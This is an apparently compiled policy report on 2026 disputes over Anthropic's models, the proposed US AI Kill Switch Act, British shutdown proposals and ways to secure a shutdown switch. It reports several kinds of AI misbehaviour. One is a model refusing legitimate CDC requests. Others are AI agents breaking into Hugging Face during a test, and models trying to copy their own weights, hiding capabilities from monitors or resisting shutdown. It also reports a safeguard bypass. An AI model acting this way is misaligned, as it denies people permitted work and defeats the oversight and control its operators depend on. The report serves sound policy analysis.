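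A model can also fail a customer without sabotage, because developers train models to refuse some requests, and a model will still refuse them on a closed network. In 2025, a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with the agency to correct the problem. The military's own testing is a reasonable defence against such refusals, since staff can try the tasks they expect to need and reject a model that refuses them.

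### Two courts, two answers

Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March and ruled them unlawful on 27 August. Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public statements, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. Lin also held that the 2010 law is aimed at covert sabotage, which does not include an open disagreement over contract terms.

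The Pentagon had also broken its own procedure. Its rules call for a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but the assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract. Nothing in the record showed that officials had considered a milder measure, such as buying from another company. Lin also found it hard to reconcile the label with the government's continuing talks with Anthropic about using its Mythos model for cybersecurity.

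The appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, took a different view when it considered the 2018 law. Its order of 8 April left the label in force during the case; The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reproduces part of it. The court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing the military's AI supply during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic had estimated that the government's measures together could cost it billions of dollars in 2026.

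The same three judges heard the case on 19 May. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Gregory Katsas was concerned that the model was "still unpredictable" and that Judge Neomi Rao called it a "fundamental black box". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson saw no evidence of malice and called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach by the government".

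On 25 September the court ruled two to one for the Pentagon, with Henderson dissenting. Katsas wrote that the department had "ample support" for finding that Claude in its systems posed a risk the law covers, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports. The majority considered it the Secretary's job to weigh the risks of a new technology.

The two rulings concern different laws, so both could stand. But the judges also differed over how much the government has to show. Lin wanted some reason to suspect that Anthropic would commit sabotage, while Katsas and Rao gave more weight to the military's judgement. The unpredictability that worried them in May is common to all such models. CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, objects in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that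 the ruling widens what can count as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors uncertain.

The America First Policy Institute, the only outside group to file a brief for the government in the Washington case, argues that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but cannot embed itself in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". This is a strong argument for buying from someone else but a weaker one for the label, because Lin agreed that the Pentagon could choose its suppliers and Anthropic had offered to help it move to another one.

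On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued in its petition that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that he skipped the notice Congress required (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). On 20 November, with the request still pending, Morse predicted that the full court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). As December approached, Anthropic had won in court against one label, but the other still kept Claude out of Pentagon work.

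### The order of 12 June

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on Friday 12 June 2026, three days after releasing Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the department told it to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The company disabled both models for all customers that evening but kept its other models running. A US official confirmed that Commerce had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

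CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* notes that the letter did not call for a general shutdown. The shutdown affected more users than the order covered because Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality. An IP address shows roughly where someone is, but it cannot distinguish a German engineer from an American colleague in the same Chicago office. Many requests also come through other companies' software, and Anthropic has no direct contact with those users. It could have asked customers for proof of citizenship or residence, but collecting it would have taken longer than one evening.

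On 26 June, Commerce allowed Anthropic to resume providing Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", while Fable 5 stayed blocked (Fortune, 2026). An approved list avoids having to sort millions of unknown users, and Commerce could have exempted such a list from the start. US organisations that used Mythos 5 to find flaws in their own software might then have kept access.

Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after the order, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. RANE (2026) reports that it then began passing some routine work, including coding and debugging, to an older model, Opus 4.8.

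### Whether using a model is an export

US export law covers information as well as goods. If an American company shows controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States, the law can treat this as an export to that person's home country, a "deemed export". Commerce can also send a company an "is informed" letter, a private notice that it now needs a licence for something it could previously do without one. It has often used these letters to block sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, believes this was the first time the government had used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

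Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* describes it as an "is informed" letter that cited two legal authorities. One is a rule about military-intelligence users in certain countries, including Russia and China, which is an odd basis for an order covering every foreigner. The other lets the government place interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

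Neither settles whether a person who asks Fable 5 a question has received an export. Giving someone the weights probably would be an export, which could bar some of Anthropic's foreign staff from access to them, but ordinary users never see the weights. Commerce has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and it wrote in 2016 that potential access to technology does not count as releasing it. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that the existing controls don't cover it.

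Commerce could reply that a foreign company can question a model millions of times and use the answers to train a copy. Anthropic has itself complained of Chinese companies doing this. Rozenshtein suggests another argument, that some answers could themselves be controlled technology, for instance if they helped someone build a cyberattack tool. But the letter restricted the models as a whole, not particular answers.

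Rozenshtein called the legal framework "facially plausible" the day before the letter became public. The Harvard essay, written after the letter's release, calls the legal backing "novel and uncertain". Those doubts seem well founded, at least for ordinary users. The company Legion Legaltech sued over the order on 23 June, but Commerce lifted the controls a week later, so the courts may not decide the question in this case.

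### Two accounts of the trigger

The government and Anthropic agree that someone found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said a "highly credible trusted partner" had demonstrated the bypass, which press reports attributed to Amazon. Sacks said the bypass could make a cyber weapon work. He said officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and issued the export order as a last resort after Anthropic refused.

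Anthropic called the bypass narrow. The demonstration it reviewed had turned up a few minor software flaws, all already known, and it said other public models could find them without any bypass. The government had given it only spoken evidence, and the letter contained no details. CEPA reports that Anthropic also complained of a 90-minute ultimatum and said that officials had never genuinely asked for its cooperation.

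These accounts are partly compatible. Officials may have told Anthropic to act within 90 minutes and taken its answer as a refusal, while Anthropic may have thought it unreasonable to withdraw a model so quickly without seeing the evidence. The main disagreement is over how dangerous the bypass was. Katie Moussouris, a security expert, read the research paper behind the dispute and concluded that the export controls "harm US cybersecurity". Her opinion is the closest to an outside assessment, but Anthropic chose her and gave her the paper. The government has not published a technical case that others could check.

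The July changes to Fable 5 do not settle the matter. Anthropic evidently could restrict the model further, which gives some support to officials who wanted a fix. But programmers lost some of the model's help with routine work, and if Anthropic resisted a fix, it might have been to avoid this kind of loss.

### Was the order a misuse of power?

Critics suspected that the administration was using the order to punish a company it was already fighting in court. Hegseth encouraged the suspicion by publicly welcoming the order as proof that he had been right to expel Anthropic. The government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other companies' models with comparable hacking ability. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the order's breadth unprecedented and says it was unclear why Commerce had singled out Anthropic.

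Other evidence suggests that the order was not a punishment. Amazon, the reported source of the warning, is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, so it stood to lose from a shutdown. Anthropic had put strong filters on Fable 5 because the model could help hackers, so concern about a bypass was understandable. Commerce lifted the order within three weeks. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Washington also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, although it did not issue an order as it had with Anthropic.

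The charge of deliberate punishment is therefore unproven. Lin's finding of retaliation does not prove it, because that finding concerns the measures of February and March, and the June order came from another department with a different stated reason. The public evidence does support a charge of carelessness, because Commerce issued an order much wider than the danger it described, on a doubtful legal basis, and gave the company little explanation.

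Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding. If that is correct, the order was closer to a false trigger than to misuse. Because officials can exercise this power within hours on the basis of one private report, a company could also harm a competitor by exaggerating a flaw in its model. CEPA describes Amazon as both an investor in Anthropic and a competitor. Nothing suggests that Amazon acted in bad faith, but a future report could come from a company with more to gain.

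### What a legitimate order would need

Few of those involved oppose the government having such a power. Days before the letter arrived, Amodei had written that the government should be able to block a frontier model if an outside assessment finds unacceptable risks, with protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Anthropic repeated the point on 12 June and asked for a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It objected to how Commerce had acted. Anthropic also warned that if a narrow bypass were enough to justify a recall, no developer could release a model, because it suspects that nobody can yet build safeguards that can't be bypassed.

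The main argument for the government's position is speed. If a bypass really gave hackers a working weapon, a months-long hearing would be useless, and publishing the evidence would teach others how to reproduce the bypass. A fair process can allow for both speed and secrecy. Officials could order a suspension at once, show the company the evidence in confidence, and have an independent technical body check it within days. The order would lapse unless that body agreed.

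An order should also restrict no more than the danger requires. If Commerce was worried about help with hacking, it could have told Anthropic to block such requests for everyone, and Anthropic would not have needed to know anyone's nationality. The ban on foreign employees was particularly hard to justify because, as Rozenshtein notes, they may include researchers needed to fix the problem.

A developer also needs to know what would trigger an order and how to get it lifted. The public explanation in July gave other companies little idea of what standard to meet. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with US interests, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic had taken part in voluntary testing with the US and British governments before the launch, so passing such a review did not protect it. Rozenshtein wants Congress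 to set the standards and the procedure, and members of both houses have since taken up the question of shutdown powers.

### Dependence on American models

The order made no exception for allies. The UK's AI Security Institute had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, but British users lost the model along with everyone else. Elly Rostoum, an analyst at CEPA, argues that the order angered Europeans and led allied governments to conclude that Washington can cut off American AI immediately, worldwide and without meaningful recourse. Rostoum does not name a government that cancelled a contract or changed its policy because of the order.

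The reasoning is still sound and is close to the Pentagon's. Hegseth did not want the US military to rely on a model that a company in San Francisco might withdraw. A European ministry has at least as much reason to worry, because it has to trust both the company and the US government. Its position is also technically weaker if it uses the model over the internet, because Anthropic can stop that service and has done so within hours when the US government told it to.

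A foreign government could ask for the arrangement the Pentagon had, with a copy of the model on its own closed network. Neither Anthropic nor the US government could then switch the model off remotely. But US export law covers exporting the weights more clearly than any other part of the business, so the US government could refuse to allow the copy. It could also block later versions, in which case the foreign government's model would still work but gradually become outdated.

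Downloadable models offer more independence. Rostoum expects Chinese systems, many with fewer safeguards than Fable 5, to match Fable 5's abilities within months, and American export controls cannot restrict them. A government that installs one on its own computers needs no one's permission to keep it running. But it has to do its own security and monitoring, and consider whether a Chinese developer may have trained hidden behaviour into the weights, a concern the Pentagon raised about Anthropic.

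Access to Mythos 5, the most capable hacking model, still depended on Washington after July. ICT Business' *US Lifts Export Controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 AI Models* reports that the model remained limited to a group of approved organisations and that Anthropic was working with the US government to widen access. A foreign bank or hospital that wanted to use the model to find flaws in its own systems had to be in that group.

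## Government power to order a shutdown: the AI Kill Switch Act

The Commerce Department used export law to stop Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 because the United States had no law on switching off an AI model. About six weeks later, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, proposed one, the AI Kill Switch Act. Lieu argues that the June order was "a blunt trade instrument" that left officials no option between doing nothing and a worldwide shutdown.

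The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026) would require the largest AI companies to keep a working way to stop their models and let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to use it. Reps. Lieu and Moran introduced it as H.R. 9917 on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (Ted Lieu's office, 2026) presents the bill as a response to both that break-in and the June order. But the copy on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, before OpenAI had discovered its role in the break-in, and the bill's wording fits neither event well.

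### Which companies and models it covers

The bill covers an AI system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at current cloud prices. To fall under the bill, a company must run such a system, or a product built on one, and offer it to others through a hosted service or something similar. The company and its affiliates must also have earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year. Anyone who offers a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use is exempt.

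The revenue test could miss new models. Fable 5 came out in June 2026, so it earned nothing in 2025. The bill doesn't define "technology" clearly enough to show whether it means a single model or the whole Claude family. Anthropic would have had no duty to be able to stop Fable 5 until 2027 at the earliest if it means a single model, but the duty could have applied from the first day if it means the family. The bill also seems to leave out models that are still in training or that only the developer's staff can use, because it covers a system only if the company offers it to others.

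The Secretary could repair some of these gaps, since the bill requires the department to update both definitions within 90 days and then every year. The department's cybersecurity agency, CISA, would do the work. CyberScoop's *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes*, an opinion article against the bill, argues that CISA would have too much discretion and that revenue and computing power are poor measures of danger. Both points are fair, but CISA can't correct a poor measure without some discretion. The computing test will need correcting. If cloud prices halved, a model that costs $150 million to train today would cost $75 million, and the law would no longer cover it even though it would be no safer.

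### What a company would have to be able to do

A covered company would need the technical ability to stop a model from answering requests, cut off users' access and shut the system down. It would also need to be able to suspend one account, one user or one pattern of use if either the company or the Secretary thought it risked a serious incident or broke the law or the terms of service. In June, a suspension order of this kind could have blocked the hacking requests that worried officials and left everyone else connected.

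The department would also have to consider requiring a graduated set of responses. The suggested responses are slowing a model down or giving it less computing power, disabling one of its capabilities, suspending it, shutting it down, and moving the work that depends on it to a backup or an earlier version. But the department would only have to consider these steps, so it could still comply if it then required only an on-off switch.

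### What counts as an incident

The Secretary may give an order only after finding that a "covered incident" has occurred. Covered incidents include interference, by a model or a person, with a lawful instruction to shut the model down. They also include behaviour the developer or operator did not intend that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage, and cases where a model hides a capability, an intention or an action from a monitor or shutdown mechanism.

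The broadest category is a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. The bill's examples include a model that changes its own safety restrictions or obtains its own weights without permission, but the bill sets no minimum harm. Read literally, the definition could include an office agent that deletes a folder it was supposed to tidy. It could also include an agent that an outsider has tricked into pursuing a different goal, so someone who wanted a model shut down might be able to cause the incident that permits a shutdown order. The main protection against such a false trigger is that an order must be proportionate.

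In another way the definition is narrow, because the incident must already have happened before the government can issue an order. Brad Carson, president of the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, praised the bill for letting the government act when a model "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm", but the text mentions credible risk only in describing the graduated measures.

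The bypass of Fable 5's safeguards would probably not have qualified under the bill. A person got around the filters, the model was not pursuing a goal of its own, and neither side reported deaths or large losses. Officials with the same information would have had to rely on export law again, although Lieu's office lists the episode among the problems the bill addresses.

### An order, an appeal and a fine

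Before giving an order, the Secretary must consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, but neither can block it. The company must comply as soon as practicable. It must preserve the model's weights and operating records, warn users where it can, and confirm that it has carried out the order. The department verifies compliance through an audit, an inspection or the model's own data. The Secretary must report to Congress, though the bill sets no deadline.

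Suppose a company receives a shutdown order from the Secretary at noon on a Monday. It has 48 hours, until noon on Wednesday, to ask the Secretary, the same official who gave the order, to reconsider. If it uses all that time, the Secretary has five days to answer, until noon the following Monday. The order stays in force throughout, and a failure to reply counts as a refusal. A company could therefore spend a week offline and lose its appeal without receiving any explanation.

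The company could also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. The Act doesn't require it to wait for the Secretary's answer, so it could probably ask the judges to suspend the order on the first day. It might not succeed, since the same court sided with the Pentagon against Anthropic.

A company that defied an order could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day, or at most $140 million for the seven days in this example. Before imposing a penalty, the Secretary would have to offer a hearing and consider the company's good faith, its past record and how serious the breach was. For other breaches, such as failing to maintain the switch, the maximum is $2 million a day.

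A fine of $20 million a day comes to $7.3 billion a year. A company that earned more than that from a model would lose less money by paying the fine than by obeying the order. The bill therefore also lets the Attorney General ask a court to enforce the order, and few companies would defy a judge.

The exemption for a "technical defect" could do more damage than the Act's drafters probably intended. A defect doesn't count as a violation if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. This is reasonable for a late form or a broken log, but a shutdown switch that fails when needed will usually have failed because of a technical defect, as OpenAI's automatic halt did on 20 September. A covered company could then repair the switch within 30 days and owe no penalty.

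### The exclusion for testing

These events are not covered incidents if they happen during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a hacking evaluation, so the bill appears to exclude the incident its sponsors cite first. CyberScoop makes the same criticism.

Some exclusion for testing is reasonable because testers try to make models misbehave, and developers would have a reason to test less if they had to report every success to the government as an incident within 15 days. The exclusion is harder to justify when a test affects someone who never agreed to take part.

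The government could argue that the testing exclusion ends once an agent enters another company's servers, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a "controlled environment". But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", and a developer could reply that its evaluation was still running. Congress could settle this by limiting the exclusion to events whose effects stay inside the test.

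### How to secure the switch and the order

The bill requires companies to have a shutdown capability but does not require them to protect it. It doesn't say who in the company may use the switch, how staff should confirm that an order came from the Secretary, or how often anyone must test the switch. A possible fine of $20 million a day gives employees who receive a convincing forged order a strong reason to obey it before checking it.

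CISA could fill the gap. Within 180 days, it must publish voluntary standards for shutting models down, and its binding rules could include security requirements, although the bill does not require any. The bill exempts the information companies submit from freedom-of-information requests, so the public could not use those requests to get descriptions of the switches, but an intruder who got into the department's files could still read them.

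A British proposal shows that legislators can address the security of shutdown orders in a few lines. *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (Sobel, 2026) calls for regulations that provide secure channels for a minister's shutdown directions. Data centres would have to hold regular exercises to check that they can receive a direction safely and carry it out, and they would have to go through a review before restarting.

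### Whether a compulsory switch is a new weakness

CyberScoop calls the required switch a back door, a flaw that engineers build in deliberately and attackers will find. It cites the Clipper chip as its main precedent but wrongly claims, as many do, that Clipper's flaw let outsiders use the government's access. It concedes that the comparison is limited because Clipper put the confidentiality of calls at risk, while a shutdown switch threatens the availability of a service.

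A developer who hosts a model can already cut off access to it. In *What even is an AI kill switch?* (Hall, 2026), Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, says a local cut-off is "probably technically trivial" and may only require someone to unplug a cable. Anthropic disabled two models in one evening, though no statute required it to have a switch. An intruder who took over those controls could have done the same, so for hosted models the bill mostly adds a new way to give the shutdown command.

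The objection is stronger where a customer runs a copy on its own closed network, as the Pentagon does with Claude. The bill requires a company to be able to stop "a covered technology of such covered entity", and a strict regulator might apply this to copies that customers run. The developer would then have to add remote deactivation to systems that are safer without it. CISA could avoid this problem by limiting the duty to computers that the company controls.

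### Harm from the shutdown itself

Banks, power grids and water systems are starting to use AI agents, and CyberScoop warns that a shutdown order would reach them too. In the Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it*, a group of lawyers and technologists argue that a switch would create new dangers for infrastructure and that regulators should focus on testing, secure design and resilience. The CrowdStrike outage gives some idea of the possible damage.

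Supporters point to the bill's graduated measures, which include moving to a backup system. Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, compares the bill to the brakes that allow a car to go fast. He expects customers to trust agents more if someone can stop them.

The bill's text only partly supports this reply. CISA must consider the risk to critical infrastructure when it writes the rules. When the Secretary gives an order, the action must be proportionate to the incident, but the bill does not require the Secretary to weigh the harm to people who depend on the model. It also doesn't require a water company to keep a backup. But a water company that cannot operate without one supplier's model is already vulnerable, because an ordinary outage at the supplier would stop it too.

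### Political abuse

Frazier and Klaassen (2026) warn in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that it is "dangerously unclear" who could order a shutdown, what it would shut off and when it would be justified. The bill names the officials who could order one, but they all serve under the president. An administration that wanted to punish a company, as Judge Lin found this one had punished Anthropic, could use the bill's loose definition of lost control to do so. According to CyberScoop, foreign governments may also avoid American AI agents if Washington can order them shut down.

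Lieu replies that the federal government already has such a power and uses it badly. His bill would add a list of incidents, a duty to consult, a report to Congress and a way to go to court, all of which would have helped Anthropic in June. But the bill does not limit export law, so officials who found the new procedure inconvenient could still send another letter like the one in June. The safeguards would apply only when officials chose to use the Act.

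The case for letting someone outside the company stop a model is that the company's own interests discourage it from doing so. Vermeer told Hall that "the incentives are just not aligned" for a developer to use a kill switch, because a shutdown costs it money and helps its competitors. Some people in the industry accept this argument, and Hall reports that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark raised the idea of compulsory kill switches in September.

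Lieu's office also cites a poll by the AI Policy Institute in which 86 per cent of voters supported a guaranteed shutdown capability. The office describes the question as being about companies' ability to stop their models. Voters may feel differently about a cabinet secretary ordering a company to do so.

### Copies that keep running

An order under the Act would bind a company, not everyone who has a copy of its model. A developer that has published its weights cannot recall them, and a developer in China might ignore the order. Vermeer describes a worldwide shutdown as "an almost impossible thing to do".

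Mark Nitzberg, who directs an AI research centre at the University of California, Berkeley, suggested to Hall that data-centre chips could require a keep-alive signal from the authorities every minute. The authorities could then shut down copies that the developer can't reach, as long as they run on those chips. But such a short interval would expose data centres to outages even more than the licensing schemes for exported chips would.

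Vermeer thinks local action could be enough for the incidents seen so far. The Hugging Face break-in supports this view, because the agents' models ran on OpenAI's computers, where OpenAI could have stopped them. A model that had copied its own weights to outside servers would be harder to stop. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, which supports the bill, says models have tried to do this in controlled tests. A legal power over developers would come too late once such a copy was running, and it works best if someone notices the trouble early. Hall quotes two other researchers, Eran Kahana and Dylan Baker, who both prioritize better monitoring over the switch.

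### The British debate

In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel had proposed the amendment on secure channels and emergency exercises by early June 2026, before Lieu and Moran introduced their bill. It was part of a wider "last-resort" power to shut down data centres or the AI systems they run. Computer Weekly reports that 11 MPs supported the amendment and that the campaign group ControlAI, which also backs the American bill, was behind it. The House of Commons had not considered it by then. Sobel later urged the House of Lords to take it up, but conceded in PoliticsHome that the power was "not without its limits".

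Sobel's version would let ministers act earlier than the American bill would, without waiting for deaths or losses. They would need reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system had helped to compromise an important computer network and that this posed a catastrophic risk, and they would have to give Parliament their reasons within seven days. If officials switched systems off themselves, the operator could ask the High Court to cancel the measure or award compensation. The power over whole data centres is less targeted, since one building may serve many businesses unconnected to the emergency.

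In September the Liberal Democrat peer Tim Clement-Jones proposed an amendment in the Lords to create a similar power. It was one peer's amendment, although TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems* and other reports made it sound like a demand from the House or one of its committees. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights did publish a report on AI that month, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), but it concentrates on discrimination, privacy and the right to a remedy.

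The UK government rejected the call for a kill switch. On 11 September the Cabinet Office said that the UK "cannot simply turn AI off", according to Lloyd (2026), in *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack*. The government's reason was that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would achieve little if the model remained available elsewhere or someone built another like it abroad, according to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), which quotes the BBC. *Britanski parlament zavrnil stikalo za izklop umetne inteligence* (2026), in the Slovenian magazine Monitor, reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, also thought one country's switch would be largely ineffective without the companies' cooperation.

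This argument is stronger in Britain than it would be in the United States, because American and Chinese companies develop most of the leading models. A British minister cannot give them orders as easily as an American official can order a company in San Francisco. But the argument doesn't address a harmful system running in a British data centre, which Sobel's amendment was written to cover.

The government has also proposed a narrower power of its own. UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments* (2026) includes a clause that would let ministers order an essential service to stop using, disable or remove another company's products when national security requires it. The clause does not mention AI, but it would cover an AI model. Because the order goes to the customer, a British electricity company would have to obey it wherever the model was running. This would protect the company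 from its own supplier, but not from an attack by a model it had never used. Ministers could require the company to keep the order secret.

On 19 October the government proposed a further amendment to help it investigate AI security incidents and prevent repeats, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Smith (2026) objects in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that the clause would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world. The government therefore seems willing to claim authority over foreign developers to get information from them, even though it doubts that a shutdown power would work.

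Mark Boost, chief executive of the British cloud company Civo, welcomed the Lords proposal but said in ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* that Britain's dependence on foreign suppliers already gives other countries a kill switch over its infrastructure. His company sells a domestic alternative, but the June order supports his point.

### Where the two proposals stood in December 2026

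Ted Lieu called for Congress to pass the American bill before the end of the year in his office's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026). Hall found it still in committee on 15 September, and there had been no vote by early December. If the bill has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

The British government had not accepted a general power to shut down AI systems. MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee renewed the pressure on 18 November with *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which lists the lack of powers to restrict or halt a model's deployment among ten critical gaps in British AI safety. Governments normally answer such reports within two months, so a reply was due in January 2027. The committee had also begun collecting evidence on a global convention on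 AI safety, which Britain could promote during its G20 presidency in 2027. Such a convention would address the government's main objection, that a model stopped in one country can keep running in another.

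## Safeguards for the switch itself

The AI Kill Switch Act would require a company to have a shutdown switch, but leaves protecting the switch largely to regulators and the company. Engineers already have several ways to protect such controls. Each has a drawback, most often delay, because a safeguard that slows an intruder can also slow someone trying to stop an accident.

### Approval by a second person

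If a dangerous command needs two people, one stolen password or one angry employee is not enough to send it. In *Two-Person Control*, a review for Sandia National Laboratories, Pedersen (2017) traces the practice to the protection of money and valuables. SPARTA's *AC-3(2)*, an entry in a catalogue of spacecraft security measures, applies it to systems that can send commands to a spacecraft.

Microsoft added second approval for erase commands to Intune in May 2025, ten months before the attack on Stryker. Microsoft's *Use access policies to require multi admin approval* describes the steps. An administrator who wants to erase a laptop submits a request with a reason, and a member of an approval group approves or rejects it. If the request is approved, the first administrator completes the command. Even the most senior administrators cannot approve their own requests.

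The main drawback of requiring approval is delay. Intune does not notify approvers that a request is waiting, so an administrator who needs to erase a stolen laptop has to contact one directly. A request expires if nobody acts on it within three days. An organisation can also lock itself out by requiring approval for changes to administrators' roles before giving approvers the roles they need.

In the security control reproduced in myctrl.tools' *AC-3(2) Dual Authorization*, NIST tells organisations to consider the risk of requiring two approvers where public safety depends on an immediate response. It also suggests rotating the duty among staff to make collusion harder. For changes to a system, NIST requires that both approvers be able to judge whether the change is correct, according to myctrl.tools' *CM-5(4) Dual Authorization*.

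There is little evidence on how well second approval works. Pedersen describes an experimental system by Potter, Bellovin and Nieh that requires a second administrator to make the same change independently, which doubles the work, and discards any change that does not match. The researchers asked users to plant a back door, and the system detected every attempt because no two users did it the same way. But the users were not working together, and two colluding administrators could have agreed on one back door.

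Criminals can also coerce both people. In December 2004 a gang held the family of one Northern Bank official in Belfast and kidnapped the wife of another. Both officials had keys to the vault, and they let the robbers take £26.5 million.

CISA recommended second approval after the Stryker attack, as did *Best Practices* (2026) from Health-ISAC, a group through which health organisations share security information. Neither CISA's alert nor Microsoft's guidance reports how many organisations use second approval or how many attacks it has stopped.

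### Shared control

Second approval is a simple case of shared control, in which any k of n key holders must agree to an action before it proceeds. In *How to Share a Secret*, Shamir (1979) showed how to divide a key into n pieces so that any k of them reconstruct it and k − 1 reveal nothing about it.

In the two-of-three version, the secret is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and each holder gets a different point elsewhere on the line. Any two points determine the line and therefore the secret. A single point is useless because a line can run from it to any height on the axis. If three holders must agree, the scheme uses a curve that takes three points to determine.

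Suppose each of three holders has a 1 per cent chance of falling under an intruder's control and a 5 per cent chance of being unreachable in an emergency, and that these events are independent. With one holder, the switch has a 1 per cent chance of being abused and a 5 per cent chance of failing when needed.

If two of the three must agree, abuse requires an intruder to control at least two of them. There are three possible pairs, plus the case in which the intruder controls everyone:

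3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ = 0.000298, or about 0.03 per cent.

The switch fails if at least two holders are out of reach:

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.00725, or about 0.7 per cent.

If all three must agree, the chance of abuse falls to 0.01³, or 0.0001 per cent. But one absent holder is now enough to block the switch, so the chance of failure is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14 per cent. The same method gives the figures for other arrangements:

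| Who must agree | Chance of abuse | Chance of failure when needed |
|---|---|---|
| One holder, with no substitute | 1% | 5% |
| Any one of three | 3% | 0.01% |
| Two of three | 0.03% | 0.7% |
| Three of three | 0.0001% | 14% |
| Three of five | 0.001% | 0.1% |

Requiring two of three holders is better on both counts than relying on one, and requiring three of five is better still, though the organisation then has to find and train five reliable people.

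In November 2025, the International Association for Cryptologic Research, a society of cryptography experts, had to cancel its online election because a trustee lost his part of the key. Three trustees each held a part, and all three parts were needed to read the result. heise online's *WTF* observes that the cryptographers had apparently considered collusion a much greater risk than locking themselves out. For the repeat election, the association required only two of the three parts, according to *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* (Schneier, 2025). This meant that one trustee could no longer ruin the vote by accident, although two could now collude.

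A single holder can also refuse to cooperate. In 2008 Terry Childs, the only administrator with the keys to San Francisco's computer network, locked the city out for weeks and at first withheld the keys even after his arrest, Pedersen reports. ICANN, which coordinates internet names and addresses, instead splits up the recovery key for the system that protects website addresses from forgery. Trusted people around the world each hold a piece, and at least five must take part to recover the key.

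With Shamir's method, someone still has to combine the pieces on one computer to use the key, and an intruder on that computer could copy it. In a threshold scheme, as NIST (2025) defines it, the holders' devices jointly sign or decrypt a message while the key stays divided. *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes* (Brandão and Peralta, 2026) invited researchers to submit designs, and NIST was still holding preview talks in October 2026.

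### How a shared weakness undoes the gain

The figures in the table depend on the holders failing independently. Suppose instead that all three approve commands through one administrator console, and that an intruder has a 1 per cent chance of capturing the console and issuing commands in their names. With two of three, the chance of abuse is now:

0.01 + 0.99 × 0.000298 = 0.0103, or about 1.03 per cent.

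That is about 35 times the earlier figure and no better than one holder with a secure console. Requiring the third holder's approval as well would only reduce it to about 1 per cent. A console that is out of service 5 per cent of the time would also raise the chance of failure from 0.7 to 5.7 per cent.

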